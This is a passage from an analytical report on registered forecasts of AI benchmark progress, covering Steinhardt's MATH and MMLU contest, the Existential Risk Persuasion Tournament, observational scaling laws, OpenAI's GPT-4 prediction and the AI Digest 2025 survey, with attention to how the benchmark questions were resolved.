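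There were good reasons to rule out calculators on MATH. Many of its problems come from competitions that ban them, and the human scores had been collected under the same ban. On some problems, a short script can try 1,000 possible answers and find the one that works, so a model with a script needs much less mathematical insight to solve them. The respondent did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it allow them.

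Others thought a forecast of what AI can do should include its tools. One pointed out that a language model could in theory contain a calculator in its own network, so it seemed odd to exclude one that ran beside it. The respondent replied that exams ban calculators without banning mental arithmetic, and that people can easily tell the two apart.

Either rule would have been reasonable, as long as forecasters knew which one applied. Even the resolver, Steinhardt, seems not to have had the ban in mind. In July 2022, he included calculators in a list of ways MATH scores might rise. He gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one in the next year if an industry lab published a paper focused on mathematics. He didn't mention that a score achieved with a calculator might be ineligible, although the comment under Barnett's question was already several months old.

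### Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023

After the first round, Steinhardt took his own advice and registered forecasts for June 2023. He and his students discussed the evidence for an hour, and he published the reasoning with the forecasts.

For MATH, he started with the trend in scores, which had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or 2.9 points a month by his calculation. At that rate, the record would reach 85.1% a year later. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of the previous speed and got 71%. He showed his working, so anyone can recompute the estimate. The two dates are nearly 16 months apart, so the rate was closer to 2.7 points a month and the estimate should have been about 70%, only about one point lower.

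He also added up the gains from possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its answers and more training on mathematical text. The median total was 21 points, which again led to 71%. From how often labs had published record-setting language models, he estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress. He then raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus community's forecast was 74%.

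For MMLU he noticed that two existing models were good at different subjects. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model with the strengths of both would score

$$67.5 + (75.0 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} = 74.2\%.$$

After allowing for further progress, Steinhardt chose a median of 82%. Hypermind's median was then 72.5%, less than the two existing models would have achieved together, and he wrote that it seemed too low.

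The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. They fell at Steinhardt's 41st and 66th percentiles, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* wrongly cites the MATH result as another example of forecasters underestimating progress. The paper also presents Steinhardt's suspicion about researchers in 2021 as fact, although by 2023 he thought the experts who made formal forecasts had done quite well.

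The eligibility rules mattered more in this round. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also included a method that scored about ten points higher, but it was trained on data that the rules excluded. Counting that method would have raised the result to about 80%, close to Steinhardt's 70th percentile.

Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. He had also wrongly assumed that the next model to set the record would keep all of Minerva's advantages. That model was a version of GPT-4 with extra training on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

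### Ranking the forecasters

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the AI experts, then the "superforecasters" (generalists with strong track records) from a separate tournament, and finally Hypermind. He was judging a competition he had taken part in. He had also resolved the MATH question himself, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy". Anyone can check the scores, but the ranking is based on only two benchmarks and on forecasts from different dates. Hypermind's forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt published his, so its forecasters had more information, but they still did worse.

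The limits that Hypermind's software placed on distributions complicate the comparison. One participant recalled that the limits had "massively constrained" some predictions in the first year. If similar limits still applied in 2022, they might partly explain a result far outside Hypermind's range. The limits could also have helped Hypermind. Steinhardt thought it beat Metaculus on MATH because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result, but the limits may have caused some of that narrowness.

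The medians are a fairer test because a limit on width affects them less. Hypermind's July 2022 medians were 5.5 points too low on MATH and 13.9 points too low on MMLU. Steinhardt's were 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 points too low on MMLU. Hypermind probably deserved to rank below him, though its error on MATH was only modestly larger.

The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. This started an argument about whether forecasters should use secret information. One reader welcomed the practice because it makes forecasts more accurate, while another replied that it breaks a promise to whoever shared the secret. A timestamp shows only that a forecast came before the public result, not whether the forecaster had inside information.

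### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and also scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024 and 2030. They made initial forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and then made final ones.

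Many of the initial forecasts were made around the time of the Minerva result, and some superforecasters seem to have missed it. The 95th percentile of the superforecasters' group forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, when the record was already 50.3%. They later raised it considerably. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's review of the first round as a warning against underestimating progress, so the two projects were not fully independent.

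The tournament had no question for 2023, so Steinhardt could not score it directly. Instead, he used Metaculus forecasts from August 2023 to estimate the probability that the 2024 scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile. For the superforecasters, the probability was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the experts, it was 15% and 30%. This was a weak test because it judged one crowd's forecasts by another's.

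The actual outcomes later supported him on the order of these two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
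| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, though they too thought each outcome unlikely. The four are not really separate tests, because the same general progress in language models affected all of them. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would probably have been wrong every time.

The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including some on energy and weapons. Across all 38, the experts' advantage also disappears, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple prediction of no change. That prediction did well because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, but it would have done very badly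 on MATH.

### The missing verdicts for 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt ended his 2023 review by looking forward to the next round, but he doesn't seem to have published a review of the 2024 or 2025 results. The matching Metaculus questions are also incomplete. Forecasting on *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed on 29 June 2025, with resolution scheduled for 29 August. After the closing date, Metaculus listed the question as "waiting to be resolved".

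An outsider can still infer how the original MATH forecast turned out. Barnett's question resolved on 1 January 2025 at 94.8%. Because a record can't fall, the score for June 2025 must be at least that high, provided the result also meets Hypermind's criteria. The 2021 forecasters had predicted 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Even in July 2022, after Minerva came out, the Metaculus community expected only 88% by June 2025.

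The last forecasts on Metaculus were much more accurate than these, but they show little skill. The community's final median on Barnett's question was 95%, almost exactly right, because by then people had seen nearly three years of results. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* similarly shows a median of 86.6% against a result of 86.4%, GPT-4's score from March 2023. To judge a forecast, readers need to know what the crowd believed well before the answer was public.

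MATH is now too easy to tell the best models apart. GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH-500, the smaller set of problems mentioned earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs *MATH Level 5*, which uses only the hardest tier of the original problems, but even there the scoring needs care. Epoch AI marks the answers with three programs. One compares the text after tidying up the notation, another checks whether answers are mathematically equal, as 5/2 and 2.5 are, and the third uses a Google language model to judge whether two answers match. When models get nearly everything right, a few marking errors can account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

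Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this stage within two years of release. A four-year contest may therefore continue after people have lost interest in its benchmarks, which could be why Steinhardt's reviews seem to have stopped after the second round. A later survey with similar questions partly avoided this problem by using newer benchmarks and asking for forecasts only one year ahead.

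## Predictions registered in 2024 for language models not yet released

Steinhardt's forecasters had to predict how good AI would be by a given date. In May 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead registered formulas that predict how a model will do on a harder task from its scores on common benchmarks. Unlike forecasts that extrapolate from the release dates of earlier models, the formulas contain no dates, so they can't be used to predict when AI will reach some level. But anyone can apply them to a new model and check whether they still work.

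### From eight benchmarks to one harder task

AI developers often use scaling laws to plan large models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* defines a scaling law as a way to estimate the loss of a costly model from the results of training cheaper ones. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Fitting a scaling law is expensive for outsiders, who would have to train a series of models themselves.

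Ruan and colleagues used models that other people had already trained. Some developers get much more ability out of the same computing power than others, so training compute is a poor guide across model families such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The team therefore replaced compute with a measure of ability extracted from eight benchmarks.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so the eight scores contain much of the same information. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured nearly 80% of that variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first roughly measures general ability, while the other two give more weight to mathematics and programming.

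The prediction for a harder task is then

$$Y_m \approx (1-h) + h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Y is the accuracy of model *m* on the task, from 0 to 1, and S is the list of the model's three component values. β holds a weight for each component, so βᵀS is the weighted sum of the components, and α is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, following an S-shaped curve. The number *h*, which had to lie between 0.8 and 1, allows for tasks on which even very weak models get some answers right. In most experiments the best fit was *h* = 1, which makes the lowest possible accuracy zero.

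The S shape matters because some researchers had argued that certain abilities are "emergent", meaning they appear suddenly in large models and can't be predicted from small ones. A sigmoid is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, so someone who tested only five models could mistake the rise for a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues tried their method on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication.

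Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the formula can also be written in terms of the scores. The table shows the weights for the Persian questions in the first version of the preprint, applied to the scores of an invented model.

| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 2.88 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| GSM8K (school-level math problems) | 2.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
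| MMLU | 1.88 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| XWinogrande | 1.22 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| ARC-C | 1.14 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| HellaSwag | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The last column adds up to 8.09. Subtracting the formula's constant of 8.19 leaves −0.10, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted accuracy of 47%.

### Held-out models and future models

The researchers collected 77 base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into chatbots, from 21 families. They fitted the curves to the 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model. The other 30 were the held-out set. On these, the typical error was about 4 points for the Persian questions and 13 for three-digit subtraction. ("Typical error" here means the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.)

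A held-out test like this is better than judging a curve by the data it was fitted to. But the researchers already had the results for the 30 stronger models while they were designing the method, and they based some of their decisions on those results. They chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. The choice mattered on three-digit subtraction, where the typical error on the held-out models was 13 points with three components, 22 with four, and 60 with one or two.

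They also moved the dividing line for the arithmetic tasks, because with the usual one, too many of the models used for fitting were already close to perfect, which made prediction trivial. They reduced the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the inputs. This made the test harder, but they decided on it after looking at the data.

For tests of AI agents, the held-out set contained only GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curves came close to these models' scores, but the scores were already on public leaderboards.

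Predictions about models that don't exist yet rule out this kind of tuning, so they are worth registering even when a held-out test has gone well.

### What the researchers registered

The first preprint contained 11 fitted formulas: four for the "emergent" tasks, two for agents, and five for math and reasoning questions with different prompting methods. Ruan and colleagues promised to test the formulas, without refitting them, on models developed after May 2024 and to report the results after four months.

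The researchers also published their code and data. The repository gives the commits of the evaluation software, so anyone adding a model can score it in the same way. The instructions for downloading scores from a public leaderboard don't specify a commit, but this is a small problem because the repository includes the scores the researchers collected.

More seriously, they didn't specify how large an error would count against the method, or which of the new models they would include. A resolver could have calculated the errors but could not have ruled that the prediction had come true.

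### How the formulas did

By 1 September 2024 the researchers had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time. They reported the results roughly on schedule, in a version of the preprint dated 25 September.

| Task | Held-out models only | With the newer models | With the newer models, predicting from training compute |
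|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5.1 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| Persian questions | 3.9 | 5.7 | 14.5 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11.0 | 9.9 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.7 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 6.9 | 7.7 | 21.2 |
| GSM8K, most common of five reasoned answers | 7.5 | 8.0 | 21.4 |

All the figures are typical errors in percentage points. The formulas did clearly better than curves based on training compute, including for the newer models shown in the charts. Training compute is a fairly weak baseline, however, because the method was developed to address how badly it works across model families.

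The arithmetic predictions were the least accurate. A prediction that is off by 10 points can still show whether a model can multiply at all, but not whether it will score above 85%. The predictions for GSM8K without written reasoning were worse for the newer models, and the researchers conceded that these were "a bit off".

The predictions may have been further off than the table suggests. The paper gives one test error for each task and doesn't specify whether it includes the 30 older models. It probably does, since the same charts show both groups. If so, the newer models alone would have a typical error of about 7 points on this version of GSM8K, compared with 2.7 for the older ones.

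The reported results cover only seven of the 11 formulas. The charts for the two agent tests still contain only the earlier models, which is a pity, because those tests are closest to the work people now want AI to do.

Some of the 20 models may also have predated the preprint. The researchers described them all as released after May 2024, but the papers they cite for two of them, Jamba and DeepSeek-V2, appeared in March and early May. Unless the researchers tested later versions, these two belong with the held-out models. Llama 3.1 405B is a proper test because Meta did not release it until July.

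### What the dated versions reveal

The preprint's dated versions show that the formulas were public two months before Llama 3.1 and that one of them changed between versions.

In the later version, the formula for the Persian questions gives HumanEval a weight of 1.55 instead of 2.88, and most of the other weights also changed slightly. This lowers the prediction for the invented model above from 47% to 42%. The September chart uses the revised curve, although the text still describes the formulas as the ones registered with the first version. The other three formulas for "emergent" tasks barely changed.

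The likely explanation is in the preprint's changelog, where an entry for 2 July mentions "minor numerical deviations" after the researchers fixed a small problem. There is no reason to suspect that they changed the formula to fit the new models, and 5 points is within the method's typical error. Still, the published result for this task isn't strictly a test of the registered formula. To run that test, someone would have to apply the first version's weights to the 20 models.

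In September, Ruan and colleagues also added three harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest tier of MATH, and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). Their method again predicted scores better than training compute did. But they fitted new curves for these benchmarks, chose a separate compute limit for each, and left out benchmarks that were too hard for existing models or too easy to predict. These are further held-out tests, and the May registration does not strengthen them.

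Contamination is a problem for both kinds of test. If a developer trained a model on questions from the eight input benchmarks, the model's scores would be too high, and the formula would overestimate its performance on the harder task. The researchers acknowledged that their method does not correct for this.

### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI had described a registered prediction more than a year earlier, in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. The company wanted to know how well GPT-4 would write code before it had finished training the model. It used HumanEval and assumed that

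$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\right] = aC^{-k}.$$

*C* is the training compute, *P* is a group of problems, and the left-hand side is the average negative logarithm of the model's pass rate on those problems. This average falls towards zero as the model gets better. OpenAI estimated the positive constants *a* and *k* from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

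According to the report, OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended and used only information it had before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report charts the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems and for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

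OpenAI's prediction was in one way bolder than those of Ruan and colleagues, because it required only the planned amount of compute. The formulas from Ruan and colleagues can't predict anything about a model until someone has tested it on the eight benchmarks.

Outsiders could check almost none of OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4. OpenAI published the prediction and the result together, and no earlier document or hash shows when it made the prediction. The report doesn't list the problems in each group. The chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and the company kept the real figure secret, so nobody else could refit the curve in absolute terms. People could run HumanEval on the GPT-4 that OpenAI sold, but their results wouldn't show what anyone had expected. The prediction may well have been as good as OpenAI described, but readers have to take the company's word for it. Publishing a hash beforehand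 would have established the date without revealing any secrets.

### Later tests

Both predictions concern an earlier generation of models, which improved mostly because developers trained them on more data with more compute. Ruan and colleagues limited their study to fairly simple prompting and left heavier use of compute at the time of answering for future work. McFadyen and colleagues found in 2026 that the amount of compute used in answering can now change a model's score by more than 10 points, so a formula without it would probably leave out a good deal of what affects scores.

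*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, found that scaling laws generally predict a model's performance most accurately when they are fitted to models close to it in size. Models trained in the same way also vary with the random seed, so training several small models is sometimes more useful than training one large one. A prediction across a thousandfold gap in compute, like OpenAI's, is therefore harder to get right and more impressive if it holds. But the paper tested its predictions on finished models, so its findings have the usual weakness of a backtest.

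Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, predicted benchmark scores without a scaling law. They gave language models a written description of a benchmark, with its name and all results removed, and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on it. Their 2,290 examples came from published papers. The best predictor, GPT-5, was wrong by an average of 14.7 points on examples from 2023 and 2024, compared with 21.4 points for always guessing the overall average.

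Some of those results could have been in GPT-5's training data, so Park and colleagues also tested it on papers from 2025 published after that data ended. The average error was almost the same, at 14.8 points, which suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for its accuracy. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary backtest, although the researchers already had the answers when they ran the experiment and could still have adjusted their method. In a small comparison, seven PhD students made predictions for 20 descriptions each. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 points from guessing the average.

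## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. It asked readers to predict benchmark scores, as Steinhardt had asked Hypermind's forecasters, but the benchmarks were newer and harder than MATH and MMLU, and the deadline was only a year away. On the survey's page, the organisers described taking part as "pre-registering your expectations for AI in 2025".

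### The questions, the rules and the respondents

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part, according to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. All 11 questions were optional. Four were about whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models, one was about AI companies' revenue and one about public concern. The other five asked for the best score by 31 December 2025 on these benchmarks:

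- RE-Bench, from METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. A system that doesn't improve on the starting code scores 0, and one that matches an expert's reference solution scores 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.
- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation.
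- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

The organisers wrote rules about which scores would count. An AI system could use any tools or scaffold that gave it no systematic unfair advantage over the people who took the same test. The computing for a task could cost no more than paying a person to do it equally well. If developers had trained a system on the test and this substantially raised its score, the organisers could adjust or disqualify the score.

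In the survey, the number of attempts allowed on each benchmark depended on how people had taken the test. *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a matching question on the prediction market Manifold, allows up to ten attempts at each Cybench task because competitions generally let teams submit several answers. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* allows systems to make repeated attempts at RE-Bench and keep the best, since the people who tried it could also see their scores. The other three benchmarks allowed one attempt.

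These rules covered attempts and computing budget, which the 2021 contest had left open. But the cost limit was hard to apply because developers often don't publish their costs. In August 2025, for example, a system called CoAct-1 reached 60.76% on OSWorld. A Manifold trader noticed that its paper didn't report the cost in dollars, but thought the score should count anyway.

The organisers recruited mostly through their own mailing list, Twitter accounts and contacts. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with them, found that 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of these had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad consequences. Epoch AI took "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that beat human workers at every task,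 seemingly including physical ones. The question Binksmith and colleagues published covered only cognitive tasks, so respondents' timelines were slightly less bold than Epoch AI's description suggests.

The results therefore describe a group that mostly expected fast progress, not AI researchers in general. Group members who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later.

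### The results

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
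| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the first ones in the 2021 contest, when the crowd was 37.6 points too low on MATH after less than a year. The survey's largest benchmark error was 20 points, on Cybench. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, so these forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

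Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Over the seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals (77.5%) contained it, close to the intended 80%. For RE-Bench, 86.6% of the 149 intervals did, but these were not independent successes because all the intervals were checked against the same result. Seven outcomes are too few to tell whether respondents' intervals were generally the right width. Very wide intervals can also raise the success rate without being informative, since an interval from 0% to 100% would have contained any FrontierMath score.

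OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the organisers could separate forecasts made before and after the announcement. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland counts 138 forecasters before it and 275 after. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards, which puts the two medians near 10% and 50%. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions, and a different mix of early and late respondents would have given a different median.

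The early group also had a harder task. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, entered her predictions on 13 December, about a week before OpenAI claimed that o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from about 2% to about 24%. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath.

### Starting figures that were out of date

The survey page gave a current best score for each benchmark, and some of these were wrong or out of date. For Cybench, the page listed 35%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't know of this result while the survey was running.

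No one can tell exactly how much this affected the forecasts. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, from 35% to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error, while the same ratio would have given about 80%, close to the result of 82%. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and suggested two other reasons for the low forecasts: some people had thought about how hard the tasks were without extrapolating past scores, and others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills.

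The later starting figure for SWE-bench Verified was also doubtful, because the organisers eventually decided that o3's 71.7% came from five attempts per problem and therefore did not count.

The revenue question was about annualized revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12. For OpenAI, the organisers used a figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the companies' total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, not the $4.7 billion shown on the survey page. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to about $22 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion, so the old figure explains less than half of the error.

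Misreading may account for some of the rest. Cotra found that she had confused annualized revenue with the year's total. She thought she had probably just multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the confusion made no difference. Of the 33 explanations that Epoch AI examined, nine referred to annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify.

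The survey's question about public concern did not specify which months of polling would count. Forecasters had to predict what percentage of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem "by December 31st 2025", but Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans about this every month. Epoch AI's figure of 0.625% is an average that depends on which months it covers, while Cotra gives 1% for December alone. The median forecast of 2% was too high by either measure.

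### Missing tasks on Cybench and RE-Bench

The organisers thought Cybench's maintainers might replace some of its tasks with newer ones, so they limited the question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper. Cotra notes, however, that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of these, and that its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39, or 82%.

The missing task hardly matters here. Claude would have scored 32 out of 40 (80%) if it had failed the task and 33 out of 40 (82.5%) if it had solved it. Both scores are far above the median forecast and fall in the same range on Manifold's market, which grouped scores by the number of tasks solved.

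The gap on RE-Bench is more serious. The question was about the best score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the result of 1.13 came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. A RE-Bench score is an average over tasks, so it depends on which tasks are included, and a system can score well above 1 on some. The organisers' estimates of the maximum score ranged from 1.25 to 2.53 across the tasks.

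If Gemini had averaged *m* on the two missing tasks, its score on all seven would have been

$$\frac{5 \times 1.13 + 2m}{7}.$$

With *m* = 0.5 this is 0.95, and with *m* = 1.5 it is 1.24. The median forecast of 1.1 would have been exactly right if *m* were about 1.03. The forecast may well have been as accurate as it looks, but we can't tell this from the five-task result.

The five tasks may also have been easier or harder to score highly on than the full seven. The estimated maximum score averages 1.82 over all seven tasks, but could average anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 over five, depending on which two are missing. Several respondents forecast scores above 1.82, apparently without noticing that the survey page had implied a maximum.

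Both results also depended on who ran the tests. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten 1.13 on RE-Bench if someone had tested them. A question about the "best performance" of any AI system is in practice about the best measured performance, so a forecaster has to predict how much testing there will be as well as how good the systems will be.

### OSWorld, a test that changed during the year

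On 28 July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that developed OSWorld, released a revision called OSWorld-Verified. The lab had addressed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions and tasks that no longer worked because websites had changed. The benchmark's page, *OSWorld*, advised people running the new version to compare their scores with the new results.

In a separate review, Epoch AI found that the revision had changed most of the task instructions and that the maintainers had changed about another 10% since then. About 10% of tasks use live data from the internet, so they can become easier or harder even when nobody edits them. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York City for the following weekend. Its scoring program checks for certain elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's web page, so no system can pass if TripAdvisor rearranges the page.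 Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, which is typical for AI benchmarks.

The survey question on OSWorld did not specify a version. A Manifold trader asked Lifland, who was responsible for the survey's resolutions, whether scores on the revised test would count. Someone, evidently Lifland, replied on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* that the question should resolve on the original version. If OSWorld's researchers could not supply a score for that version, he would estimate one or annul the question.

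Estimating original scores from revised ones would have been hard. Another trader compared systems that had scores on both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26–28% on the original and about 36% on the revision, whereas OpenAI's computer-using agent had fallen from 36% to about 31%. Because one score rose and the other fell, no single correction would convert new scores into old ones.

The organisers first recorded a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The higher figure matches a score that Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-using agents, had announced on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't explain how either figure relates to the original version, and by December the score was probably for the revised one. For at least one question in their 2026 survey, the organisers set a rule in advance to use the latest official version,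 according to Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*

The correction doubled the error of the median forecast, from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved the result into a different range on Manifold, where the market resolved to 70–80%. Epoch AI updated the figure in its table but left the description of the forecast as "fairly close" in the text and the 66.3% figure in an appendix. Readers can't tell which result Epoch AI used to calculate that 85.8% of the intervals contained the right answer.

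Simular presented its score as better than human performance because college students had completed 72.36% of the tasks in 2024. The difference is less than one task, and the students had taken the original test, before the maintainers corrected tasks that might have been unfair to them.

AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported an even higher score, 76.26%, in October. Epoch AI's analysis doesn't mention it. The organisers may have rejected the score for its cost or for contamination, or they may have missed it. If it was eligible, the recorded result is still too low.

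By August 2026, the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2%, and OSWorld's researchers had released a second edition of the benchmark.

### Whose score counts on FrontierMath

OpenAI reported about 25% on FrontierMath for o3, but did not publish how much it had spent. The survey's rules excluded scores that cost more than human work, so the organisers had to estimate how much of the 25% would count. They explained their method in a comment on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*.

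OpenAI's chart also showed a lower score of about 8%, apparently from a much cheaper run. The organisers guessed that o3 cost $20 per problem at 8% and $10,000 at 25%. For people, they guessed $200 and $1,000. At 8%, o3 was therefore ten times cheaper than a person, and at 25% it was ten times more expensive. On a logarithmic scale the costs are equal halfway between the two scores:

$$8 + 17 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log 10 + \log 10} = 16.5\%.$$

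The organisers first put this at roughly 16%. They then decided that they had probably mistaken OpenAI's total spending for the cost per problem. With new guesses of $7 and $1,200, o3 was about 29 times cheaper at the lower score and only 1.2 times more expensive at the higher one. The two costs were now equal at about 24%, which became the survey's starting figure.

The published calculation shows that a reasonable-sounding rule can depend heavily on guesswork. Reinterpreting one remark about spending moved the score by eight points, which would have changed the resolution if the deadline had been in December 2024.

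The starting figure of 24% was based on OpenAI's own test, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath. Epoch AI says its scores are often somewhat lower than OpenAI's, and its highest score for o3 was about 18.7%. The record therefore rose by 22 points during the year on Epoch AI's scores, compared with 17 points in the survey's figures. Respondents who added a year's progress to 24% started about five points above Epoch AI's score, which may account for some of the overestimate among people who answered after o3.

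The rules named AI Digest as the source for the result, but they did not specify whose tests AI Digest should use. Traders on a second Manifold market about FrontierMath argued over this at length. OpenAI had reported 32% for o3-mini with its own scaffold, more than twice Epoch AI's figure. One trader thought a score meant nothing unless every model took the test under the same conditions. Another replied that the question was about AI systems, so a better scaffold was legitimately part of the forecast. The survey's rules explicitly allowed scaffolds, which supported the second view, but the organisers used a score from Epoch AI.

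This uncertainty may help explain an odd forecast on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a public version of the same questions. In November 2025 its crowd still expected 59.8% on FrontierMath, almost 20 points above the eventual result and much further off than the AI Digest survey's median from a year earlier. Some forecasters may have expected a company's own score to count, and many may have left old forecasts in place.

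OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to all but 50 of the problems and their solutions, which is another reason to prefer scores from someone else. The organisers also promised to use only the original problems if Epoch AI added new ones. Epoch AI added a harder tier in the summer of 2025, and without the promise there would have been a further dispute about which problems the question covered.

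### OpenAI's risk levels

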